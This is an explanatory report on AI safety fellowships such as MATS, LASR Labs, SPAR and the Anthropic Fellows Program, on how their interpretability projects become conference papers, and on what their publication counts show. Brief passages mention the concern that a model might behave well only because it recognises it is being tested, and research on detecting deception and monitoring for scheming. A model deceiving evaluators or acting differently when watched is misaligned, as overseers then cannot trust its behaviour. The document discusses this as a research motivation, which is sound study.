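# AI safety fellowships and the interpretability papers they send to machine learning conferences

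## Which programs are these, and what counts as one of their papers?

An AI safety fellowship is a research apprenticeship, usually three to six months long, in which newcomers work with an experienced mentor on ways to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Since about 2022, several programs have started in Berkeley, London and online. Most encourage their fellows (called scholars or mentees in some programs) to write a research paper. Many of these papers are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Some have appeared at the three big machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

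Some people think these programs brought safety concerns into academic research, while others think they drew safety researchers toward work that is easy to publish and score. Both views can be partly right, and weighing them requires being clear about which programs and papers are in question.

### What the programs ask of a fellow

MATS (originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars) is an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It reports having 631 alumni. MATS places fellows in streams, each led by one mentor or by several who share a research agenda, and compares applying to a stream with applying to a PhD supervisor. The main program takes 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Fellows can expect at least an hour with their mentor each week, plus help from a research manager. The only formal requirements have traditionally been a research plan midway through the program and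 a presentation at a closing symposium.

So when a MATS fellowship produces a paper, it is because the mentor and the fellow wanted one. In the stream run by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, fellows frequently get further funding and mentorship to finish their project, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper", according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Across the program, roughly 80% of the fellows in recent cohorts who applied for the extension phase were accepted, which gave them a further 6 to 12 funded months.

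LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) builds its whole program around writing a paper. Fellows work in teams of three or four under one supervisor. They spend the first week criticizing a handful of proposed projects, and each team spends the remaining twelve writing and submitting an academic-style paper. LASR Labs tells applicants that the published paper will be evidence to later employers that they can do research. It reports that the 2024 round produced five papers, which at three or four fellows per team suggests a cohort of 15 to 20.

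SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, takes much less time. It began as an intercollegiate program of groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, according to its early call for advisors, and the nonprofit Kairos now runs it. Fellows work remotely for three months, for 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can keep a job or continue a degree. Mentors can be fairly junior, since SPAR looks for research experience like that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. This makes the program easy to enlarge. The fall 2025 round had 309 fellows on 80 projects, by Kairos's count. For the latest round, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

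The Anthropic Fellows Program is the only one of the four run by a company developing frontier AI models. When Anthropic announced it in 2024, it planned a six-month pilot in which each of 10 to 15 fellows would produce a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. By January 2026, the term was four months and the goal had loosened to a public output, such as a paper submission. Fellows are not employees, and they mostly work with open models and public interfaces. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. The program has also expanded beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers office notice, lists separate tracks in reinforcement learning, machine learning systems, and economics and policy.

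| Program | Length | Format | Pay | Latest cohort size | Stated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks (January–April 2027); 10 weeks in autumn 2026 | Full-time, Berkeley or London, in streams | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel (winter 2027) | 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned (summer 2026) | Research plan and symposium presentation |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks (January–April 2027) | Full-time, London, teams of 3–4 | £15,000, plus food and flights (2027) | About 15–20, inferred from five papers (2024) | One submitted paper per team |
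| SPAR | 3 months | Part-time, remote | No stipend advertised; $7,000 in prizes, shared, at one year's Demo Day | 309 (fall 2025); well over 500 expected (latest round, 2026) | Demo Day presentation; most projects lead to a paper or preprint |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months (6 at the 2024 launch) | Full-time, Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 or £2,310 a week (cohorts of May and July 2026) | No single-cohort figure; over 200 in total since early 2025 | A public output, such as a paper submission |

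Anthropic pays about 2.4 times as much as MATS, whose winter stipend comes to $1,600 a week, although MATS also provides free housing and meals. None of the four programs requires previous experience in AI safety research, and for many fellows the paper they write in the program will be their first.

Other programs are similar. Astra, in Berkeley, pays its fellows and meets in person, according to an applicant's account in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). It lasts about six months, according to the personal list *Programs Directory*. ERA runs for ten weeks in Cambridge, England, according to C2D3's *ERA*. LASR Labs recommends PIBBSS and Pivotal as alternatives to its own program. AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the part-time programs, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*.

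### Preprints, workshop papers and main-conference papers

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put online themselves. Nobody has to approve its findings first, so it can come out quickly, and most readers in machine learning encounter papers as preprints.

A workshop paper is one accepted to a one-day meeting attached to a conference. The meeting's organizers select the papers, usually through a lighter process than the main conference's. One such workshop at ICLR consists of invited talks, poster sessions, a few oral presentations and a panel. Workshops often welcome short papers and unfinished work. Most publish no formal proceedings, so authors can usually send a fuller version to a main conference later.

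A main-conference paper has passed full peer review, in which several reviewers score each paper and the conference rejects most submissions. Hiring committees and other researchers count only this kind, of the three, as a proper publication.

Programs often don't distinguish between workshop and main-conference papers when they describe their results. In their announcement *SPAR Spring 2026*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) write that past participants have "published at NeurIPS and ICML", which could mean either. LASR Labs reported that four of the five groups in its 2023 round had papers accepted "to workshops (at NeurIPS) or conferences (ICLR)", without giving a separate count for each. Its claim for 2024 is clearer: all five papers were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. Its newest call includes acceptances at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", where "workshops" may apply to all three conferences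 or only to ICML, but also gives an exact figure of three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025.

Some of the blurring between workshop and main-conference papers is innocent, because a workshop shares the conference's name, building and week. The blog post *NeurIPS 2025* (2025) makes clear that the three interpretability papers it describes were presented at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, but "three papers at NeurIPS" would have been common usage. A project can also move from preprint to workshop to main conference within a year, so the right label depends on the date. Still, a program that competes for applicants and donors has little reason to choose the less prestigious label. A total that mixes preprints, workshop papers and main-conference papers, such as MATS's figure of more than 215 publications, has to be broken down by type before it can support a conclusion about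 academic influence.

It can also be unclear which program a paper belongs to. From here on, a paper counts as a program's if its authors credit the program in the acknowledgements, or if the program claims the paper on its own pages. For example, MATS published a list of its summer 2025 projects with the fellows, mentor and research track for each. One entry, on monitors for scheming in a model's visible behavior, lists Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper as fellows and Marius Hobbhahn as mentor. A paper that grew out of that project would count, but one that either fellow wrote two years later in another job would not, unless it credited MATS. The blog post alone isn't enough to count its three workshop papers, because it mentions no program.

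The rule's weakness is that it measures only a paper's association with a program. A mentor may have planned the project long before the fellow arrived, and the paper might have appeared anyway, so an acknowledgement can't establish what difference the program made.

### Six terms from interpretability

One made-up example can illustrate all of them. A language model receives the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and should continue with "Paris".

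The model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called **activations**, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has long been popular for experiments, the list has 768 entries. The 768 numbers at the word "Tower" should contain some trace of the fact that this landmark is in France.

Looking for it one number, or neuron, at a time usually works poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons tend to respond to several different kinds of thing. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers at once. A **feature** is a direction that they take to stand for one concept, here perhaps "France".

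A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without choosing the concepts in advance. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions, b is a constant, and the f's are strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions. At "Tower", a good SAE might leave three strengths above zero, on directions that a person would label "landmark", "France" and "tall structure". Someone assigns these labels afterwards by looking at which texts activate each direction, and the labels can be wrong.

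A **circuit** is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the example, one component might copy the information about France from "Tower" to the end of the sentence, and another might turn "city" plus "France" into "Paris". Real networks can compute in less obvious ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to use Fourier transforms for modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2), a method researchers recognized only in retrospect.

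A **probe** starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. It is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cutoff, trained on activations from labeled examples. Given a thousand sentences about France and a thousand about other countries, it learns to tell them apart. Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe picks up a correlation, so the information may be present in the activations without the model using it.

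In **steering**, the researcher adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the model is running, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. If v points away from "France" and toward "Italy", the model may answer "Rome". Such a change is better evidence than a probe's success that the direction affects the model's behavior.

### Why people worried about AI risk took this up

Developers design the process that trains a network, and the network's methods emerge from the training. Sharkey and colleagues write that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. A network's good behavior is weak evidence of how it works. In their review, they mention image models that recognize a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it, a method that fails on photos of fish in water.

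AI safety researchers worry that a capable model might behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested, rather than because it has no harmful aims. The model would give the same answers in either case, so more tests of the same sort would not separate the two. A method that examines the computation behind the answers might. Sharkey and colleagues therefore list monitoring AI systems for signs of thinking related to dangerous behavior as the first aim of interpretability research. Changing a model's internal mechanisms and predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations come soon after. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, describes similar goals for his stream, including detecting deception and using interpretability to stop models from realizing that they are being tested.

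This argument is about what interpretability would be good for if it worked, and the field still has "considerable distance to cover", according to the review. Some of the aims on the review's list are also not about safety, such as better training, more efficient use of models and the extraction of scientific knowledge from them. Any of these might interest a researcher with no worries about AI, so a paper with "interpretability" in its title isn't necessarily safety research.

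The programs also cover more than interpretability. Of the more than 130 projects that Covarrubias and Topaz announced for spring 2026, 18 were in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms. MATS cut interpretability's share of its winter 2025 cohort to make room for more work on evaluations and on the oversight and control of AI systems.

### A conference is not a university

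Universities send a great deal of work to NeurIPS, but so do companies, nonprofits and governments, so a paper's appearance there doesn't show that it has reached academia. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, brought ten papers to the 2025 meeting (UK AISI, *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, nine of whom gave a university as their affiliation. The others listed AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or independent research organizations, and one listed MATS.

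The mentors are a similar mix. MATS advertises researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and although its address is in Berkeley, it is not formally part of UC Berkeley. LASR Labs has tended to draw its supervisors from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, the evaluation group Apollo Research and leading British universities. SPAR's list for spring 2026 includes Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT as well as companies and think tanks. A fellow can write a paper under a company researcher, present it at NeurIPS and take a job at the same company without any university being involved. Acceptance at NeurIPS means that reviewers thought the work good enough for the conference, but it takes separate evidence to show that professors and their students then took up the question.

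## How does a three-month project become a conference paper?

The project usually takes longer than three months. In MATS, a project can begin during the selection process, and most fellows keep working for months after the main program ends. Peer review then takes several more months. Neel Nanda's stream is the easiest to follow through these stages because he explains publicly how he chooses and supervises his fellows.

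### Selection by doing research

For Nanda's round of August 2025, applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem and sent him a write-up with a summary, according to the listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*. They could choose their own problem or one from his long list of suggestions, and he encouraged them to use language models. He told them he would learn something new from the ideal application. The applicant would pick a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly, roughly as in a conference paper but at shorter length.

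About 32 applicants then enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For three weeks they work part-time, reading papers and trying out projects of a few days each. For two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight people for the 12-week research phase, based largely on how their sprints went.

In the winter of 2023–24, a similar process started with 30 people and ended with ten, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects in the research phase, so they began it with a partner, a question and two weeks of results.

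All this takes months, so Nanda's applications open before those of other streams, as Ha (2025) explained in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*. In the summer 2026 round, a successful applicant was involved for at least eight months. Applications were due on December 23, exploration ran from February 2 to March 6, and the research phase ran from June 1 to August 21.

Most MATS fellows come in by a shorter route. For winter 2027, applicants to the empirical track take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test that lasts 3 to 5 hours. Mentors then review the applications, often with interviews or work tests of their own, and MATS matches applicants with mentors using both groups' rankings. Nanda's process gives him much more to judge by, but about three quarters of the people in his exploration phase don't get a place in his research phase.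 By Nanda's account, five of the people he turned down in the cohort before the August 2025 call found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. According to MATS, Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now has his own MATS stream, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take.

### Supervision for an hour and a half a week

In the research phase, each pair writes an interpretability paper. Nanda meets each pair for 1.5 hours a week and answers some questions on Slack. Over 12 weeks, the meetings add up to 18 hours. The two fellows each work 40 hours a week, for a combined 960 hours over the same period.

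According to Nanda, so little supervision can be enough because fellows can do the daily coding and run the experiments themselves, and an experienced person can quickly supply the research judgment they lack. That judgment takes years to acquire because feedback is slow and unreliable. Nanda can tell a pair that their question is a dead end, point them to a paper that already answers it, or suggest another explanation for their result. This would explain how newcomers manage to write papers. Five of his eight fellows in the cohort before the call had minimal experience in interpretability.

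Nanda, a mentor, says that the typical fellow publishes at least one co-first-author paper at a top machine learning venue, and that all his recent fellows have done so. (Co-first authors share first place in the author list, which in this field normally goes to whoever did most of the work.) Both claims are his own, and he made them while recruiting.

Other fellows get varying amounts of a mentor's time. Rocket and colleagues found that in winter 2023–24, mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, and an average of three. The amount seems to matter, since MATS alumni surveys found that the mentors who had provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

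### Research managers

MATS also employs research managers to keep projects moving. The role grew out of a trial in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Every week, a staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then compiled the answers into a report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins.

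According to MATS, research managers now meet weekly with most fellows and mentors and can help fellows prepare conference submissions. They also help with grant applications, and some coach fellows on productivity or careers.

It is hard to tell how much research management affects the papers. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more because of it, but gaining only ten productive hours, which is 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week. These answers are rough guesses, and there was no comparison group. Fellows found the managers more helpful after the main program, when mentors were less involved.

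### Why ten weeks wasn't enough

The winter 2023–24 research phase at MATS ran for ten weeks and ended with ten-minute talks. A staff member described fellows in this phase as "incredibly time crunched". According to MATS's retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, fellows who stayed for it generally said that they had only begun to build momentum in the main program and were far from publishable results.

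Those fellows had all chosen to continue, so the evidence leaves out anyone who finished a paper in ten weeks and left. Only 16 of the 36 fellows answered the survey at the end of the extension, and 18 took part in the follow-up about five months later. In January 2026, MATS (2026) reported that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension and that it accounts for around 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

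In spring 2024, 50 fellows applied for the extension and MATS accepted 36. The extension ran from April 1 to July 25, although fellows could start later. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the quality of the research plan and whether the fellow had found outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of AI safety work. In the research plan, fellows named the danger from AI that motivated them and explained how their project might reduce it. Many reused parts of the plan in their grant applications. MATS now funds the extension itself, and reviewers score the fellows' earlier assignments without knowing who wrote them.

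The extension had fewer events and less contact with mentors. Some fellows felt isolated, but most liked having the time to finish their experiments and write them up. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more room to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

Two submission deadlines fell during the extension, May 22 for NeurIPS and May 29 for a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. MATS observed that such deadlines tend to shape what fellows focus on and proposed fitting projects more closely to them in future.

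### From first experiment to publication

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) studies transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what one part of a network computes. MATS lists Dunefsky and Chlenski as fellows. Judging by the dates, they were probably in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and the project probably began in Nanda's December sprint.

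The conference dates below come from NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* and meeting schedule, and from ICML's workshop guidelines and call for workshop proposals (ICML, 2024). The paper first appeared publicly as a forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, 2024).

| Date | Program or conference | Transcoder paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2023 | Nanda's training phase begins with 30 people | |
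| December 11–22 | Two-week research sprint (dates worked out from the length of the phase) | Possible start of the project |
| January 8, 2024 | Research phase begins in Berkeley | |
| March 15 | Research phase ends | |
| April 1 | Extension phase begins | |
| April 30 | | Post on the AI Alignment Forum |
| May 15 | NeurIPS deadline for abstracts | |
| May 22 | NeurIPS deadline for full papers | Latest possible submission |
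| May 29 | Deadline for the ICML interpretability workshop | |
| June | ICML workshops answer authors by June 17 | Preprint |
| July 25 | Extension phase ends | |
| July 26–27 | ICML workshops take place in Vienna | |
| July 30 | NeurIPS authors can start replying to their reviewers | |
| September 25 | NeurIPS announces its decisions | Acceptance |
| October 30 | NeurIPS deadline for final versions | |
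| December 10–13 | Main NeurIPS sessions in Vancouver | In the main proceedings |

A pair that kept its sprint project had about 23 weeks between the first experiment and the NeurIPS deadline. The official research phase covered fewer than ten of those weeks. It ended in March, almost ten weeks before the deadline, so a fellow who stopped then would have missed about as much working time as the phase had provided. The conference took place a year after the sprint.

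NeurIPS authors could begin replying to their reviewers five days after the extension ended. Fellows who had already left for a job or a PhD presumably had to reply in their spare time. Readers could see the transcoder results online more than three weeks before the submission deadline and more than seven months before the conference.

The ICML workshop was much quicker, with about two months between its deadline and the event. It accepted short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to eight, and welcomed negative results and open-source software, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*. Its deadline was a week after that of NeurIPS, so authors could in principle shorten the manuscript they had just finished and send it to the workshop too. In 2026 the deadline was May 8, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*. That was six weeks after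 the scheduled end of Nanda's research phase for that winter.

Missing a main-conference deadline delays a submission by a few months. After NeurIPS in May 2024, the next deadlines were ICLR on October 1, ICML on January 30, 2025, and NeurIPS again on May 15, according to *Conference dates*, a researcher's personal list. Authors whose papers NeurIPS rejected on September 25 had six days to revise them for ICLR. If the deadlines stay near these dates, a six-month extension will always include at least one, and a one-year extension will usually include three.

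The newest MATS timetable fits the conferences even better, because fellows from each of the three cohorts MATS now runs a year can aim for a different conference soon after their main program. The summer 2026 research phase in Nanda's stream ended about six weeks before the calendar date of the 2024 ICLR deadline. The autumn main program ends on December 4, about eight weeks before the calendar date of the 2025 ICML deadline. A 12-week winter program starting on January 19 would end about a month before NeurIPS papers are usually due. This may be a coincidence, since MATS says it runs three cohorts to expand the capacity for safety research and training.

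### How the other programs find the time

LASR Labs puts more people on each paper than MATS does. A LASR team's 12 weeks add up to 36 to 48 person-weeks, compared with 20 to 24 for a MATS pair in the main program. LASR Labs also counts a preprint as a submitted paper, so a team can meet its goal by the last day without waiting for a conference. The preprint might still need months of revision before a main conference accepts it.

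SPAR fellows work part-time, for a total of roughly 65 to 260 hours, compared with 400 in a ten-week MATS program. One three-month SPAR project from 2023 ended in a forum post, andyrdt's *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), on how a chat model declines harmful requests. The post presented "initial experiments" on a single open model, Llama-2-7b-chat, intended as a basis for further work. The paper came six months later and involved more people. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 models. Andy Arditi, who had written the post, wrote the paper with a group that included his SPAR mentor and Nanda.

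The Anthropic Fellows Program originally aimed for every fellow to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper, the most ambitious goal of the four. It then lasted six months, about as long as the 23 weeks in the MATS calendar. The term is now four months, and one way to save time is to shorten the search for a topic. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. In the MATS stream that Anthropic researchers run, fellows similarly hear pitches at the start, have about a week to try out projects, and begin their assigned one in week two.

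### What makes interpretability suitable

A three-month project has to start quickly and can't depend on anything that takes months to obtain. Much interpretability research meets these conditions. Some of the reasons are documented, and others are inferences from how the programs work.

Probes, SAEs and steering all require access to a model's activations, and companies that sell access to their models normally let outsiders see only the text. Researchers outside those companies therefore use models that anyone can download. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which are small by current standards. Arditi and colleagues used open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some other safety research is harder to do from outside. In a comment under the winter 2023–24 retrospective,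 Nanda suggested that research on overseeing AI systems generally takes a lot of computing power and access to the most advanced models. He was less sure whether this applied to research on controlling AI systems.

MATS offers a computing budget of $24,000 per fellow for winter 2027, and Anthropic offers about $15,000 a month. Fellows get this money whatever their topic, so the budgets don't show whether interpretability is cheaper than other research. The small models in the transcoder paper suggest that it can be cheap, though a project on a 72-billion-parameter model costs far more to run.

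When MATS asked fellows which technical resources had helped, those in interpretability usually mentioned existing tools and tutorials, such as TransformerLens, a free library for reading and changing a language model's activations. They also mentioned Nanda's training phase. Fellows add to these resources too. The transcoder code is public, and Anthropic fellows released tools for tracing circuits in open models. Fellows who worked on evaluations also had shared tools, including Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute with its own tutorials.

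Interpretability experiments seem to be quick, but this is mostly an inference. Nanda expects applicants to make progress within 20 hours, and he has helped some people write papers based on two-week sprints. A researcher can often test a steering vector on a small model in an afternoon and, if it fails, try another the same day. This evidence doesn't compare interpretability with other fields, and Nanda's applicants are a selected group who may have been unusually fast.

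The last feature is that a mentor can hand over a ready-made problem. Nanda's list of suggestions is one example, and he looks for problems that researchers can study on today's models, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. Mentors hand over problems in other fields too, as the Anthropic pitches show. This is probably easier in interpretability, because a question such as "which parts of this model make it refuse a request?" already specifies the model and the behavior, and there are standard methods to try first. Agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical field concerned with when people can justifiably trust AI systems, requires background that a mentor can't supply in a list of problems. MATS warns applicants to its agent foundations stream that without much mathematics they would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and that without philosophy they might not see which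 theorems would be useful.

Interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research in MATS in winter 2023–24, but that doesn't prove that it suits a three-month project. Nanda alone mentored ten of the 63 fellows in that cohort, more than a third of those working on interpretability. With different mentors, the share could have been much lower on the same timetable.

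## How many papers have the programs produced, and what do the counts show?

None of the four programs reports how many interpretability papers its fellows have published at main conferences. Their figures cover all research topics, and most combine main-conference papers with preprints and workshop papers.

### The programs' own figures

As of autumn 2026, the MATS website reports totals for the past four years of over 215 research publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. When MATS was recruiting for summer 2026, with a January deadline, it reported 446 fellows, over 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Both sets of figures come to about one publication for every three fellows, if the 631 alumni that MATS now reports are the right group to divide by, so publications grew about as fast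 as the program did. Citations per publication rose from about 49 to about 79, probably partly because older papers keep collecting citations.

Anthropic gives a percentage rather than a count. In a call for applications that closed in January 2026, it said that over 80% of fellows "in our previous cohorts" had produced papers. Later versions of the claim are narrower. UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice on a university website, gives the figure for "one of our earlier cohorts", and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a 2026 article on a technology jobs site, applies it to the first cohort. Anthropic planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people, so the claim may rest on as few as nine fellows, in a program that has had more than 200. The percentage also doesn't show how many papers conferences accepted, or how many there were, since several fellows may have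 shared one.

LASR Labs makes the most specific claim. In its call for winter 2027, it mentions three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one chosen for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers get. It also mentions a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. In its previous call, LASR Labs said that NeurIPS had accepted 50% of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. If the three papers are that half, the cohort wrote six, but the older call doesn't separate the main conference from its workshops, and some of the three may come from an earlier cohort. Neither call gives the papers' titles, and LASR Labs also runs projects on AI control and evaluations, so the three may not all be about interpretability.

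SPAR gives no total. It says on a page for applicants, *Research program for AI risks*, that ICML and NeurIPS have accepted its research and that most projects result in papers. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025) repeated the claim about ICML and NeurIPS in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, an invitation to see the results of more than 90 projects. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. If most of those lead to papers, that round alone will produce at least 69, about a third of the number MATS reports for four years. Many SPAR papers are presumably preprints that never reach a main conference, since fellows work part-time for three months.

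### Interpretability papers at main conferences

Counting these papers means combining two kinds of record. The MATS research page lists the fellows behind most items but not the venues. It also mixes technical papers with essays and policy work, and one recent item tests whether language models obey US employment law when they help with hiring. ML Anthology, an online catalogue of machine learning papers, lists authors and venues but not programs.

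In the table below, the middle column contains interpretability papers known to be linked to a program and to have appeared at a main conference. The right-hand column counts the main-conference papers listed in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, whether or not fellows wrote them.

| Conference | Confirmed papers, by program | All of Nanda's main-conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR and ICML 2023 | — | 2 |
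| ICLR 2024 | MATS: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 2 |
| ICML 2024 | — | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | MATS: *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*; SPAR: *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | 4 |
| ICLR 2025 | — | 3 |
| ICML 2025 | — | 5 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | — (LASR Labs claims three papers without giving titles) | 2 |
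| ICLR 2026 | — | 5 |
| ICML 2026 | — | No entries yet |
| NeurIPS 2026 | — | No entries yet |

The true number of papers is almost certainly much higher than the three confirmed. A dash means only that there is no confirmed match, and fellows may well have had papers at that conference.

The transcoder and refusal papers are also in Nanda's list, which leaves 22 others. Many of these probably belong in the middle column, and their acknowledgments would show which ones do. Nanda claims that his typical fellow publishes at a top venue. The list is long enough to make this plausible, since about 60 fellows writing in pairs need only 15 papers for half of them to have one. It can't prove the claim, because some of the papers come from elsewhere, including one from ICLR 2023 with Nanda himself as first author.

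*A Is for Absorption*, a paper on sparse autoencoders, may well have come from LASR Labs. It appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and at the main conference in 2025, according to ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac*. All five of LASR Labs' papers from 2024 went to NeurIPS workshops, but the timing alone can't confirm that this was one of them.

Nanda's list also shows how much a total depends on what one counts. He has 46 entries in ML Anthology: 24 main-conference papers, 18 workshop papers and four journal articles. Seven papers appear as both workshop and main-conference papers under nearly the same title, and another has two workshop entries. Without the repeats, 38 titles remain. Combining several mentors' lists would create more repeats. *SAEBench*, an ICML 2025 paper with 15 authors, is in Nanda's list, Bloom's list and ML Anthology's listing for *Conmy, Arthur*. MATS doesn't say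 whether a paper that moves from a workshop to a main conference counts once or twice toward its total of 215.

### One publication, 29 authors

The totals also depend on what share of a paper's authors must come from a program for the paper to count. MATS lists *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, among its publications, and names one of the 29 authors, Joseph Miller, as a fellow. The review appeared in a journal, so a count of conference papers would exclude it. In a count of publications, it presumably adds as much as the transcoder paper, which had two fellows among its three authors. A count of citations would presumably include all of the review's citations.

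One could divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. MATS would then get about 0.03 of the review and 0.67 of the transcoder paper. This would be fairer to the review's other 28 authors, but it would treat unequal contributions as equal. For example, MATS would get only a fifth of the credit for its ICLR 2024 paper in the table, even though the one fellow among the five authors, Hoagy Cunningham, is the first author. A more informative count would include only papers with a fellow as first or co-first author. Anthropic used that standard when it set the original goal for its fellows, but none of the programs uses it for its published totals.

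Projects can also pass through more than one program. The refusal paper started in SPAR, and Nanda, a MATS mentor, joined the authors later. Two programs could each reasonably claim a paper like this, and adding their totals would then count it twice.

### Recent fellows have had less time to publish

Papers take a long time to appear, so the newest fellows lower any average of papers per fellow. An unsigned analysis of MATS data, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, gives the number of fellows in each cohort with at least one publication.

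The origin of this analysis is uncertain. It is one of 31 in *MATS fellow selection*, a set dated May 10, 2026, that has no named author and is not on MATS's own website. It uses anonymized application records and mentors' ratings of fellows, which suggests that the author is at MATS or close to it. It also has small inconsistencies, such as one table showing 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 with a publication and the next showing 13. The numbers are rough indications at best.

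In cohort 6.1, 31 of 33 fellows had a publication. The author warns against comparing such figures directly, because fellows in cohort 6.0 had about two years to publish and those in 9.0 had only about six months. Another problem is that cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to stand for extension phases, and the author assigned anyone who took part in two cohorts to the later one. If so, 6.1 contains only the people from summer 2024 who stayed on, while 9.0 contains everyone from winter 2026. Combining the two parts of each cohort makes the comparison fairer.

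| Main program | Fellows with a publication, main program only | Fellows with a publication, extension | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 (5.0 and 5.1) | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 (6.0 and 6.1) | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| Winter 2025 (7.0 and 7.1) | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0 and 8.1) | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 12 of 87 | No separate figure | 14% |

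The gap between summer 2024 and winter 2026 is smaller this way but still large, and probably most of it exists because recent fellows have had less time to publish. MATS has been growing, so a large share of its alumni finished recently, and the rate of one publication for every three fellows understates what they will eventually produce. Citations lag even more. Fellows in cohort 6.1 averaged 38 citations, and those in 9.0 averaged two.

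Another part of the same analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, comes closest to a count for major conferences. It uses a voluntary alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Based on its percentages, about 68 of 106 respondents reported a publication after MATS, and about 35, or roughly half of those who had published, reported a paper at a top-tier conference. The author warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the true shares are probably lower. These papers, too, could be on any topic.

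### Would the fellows have published anyway?

In every cohort in the table, fellows who stayed for the extension published more often than those who left. The extra months may have helped them finish their papers, or MATS may have kept the people whose projects were already going well. Selection also makes it hard to tell how much the program as a whole helps people publish. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and people who can win a place might publish without the program.

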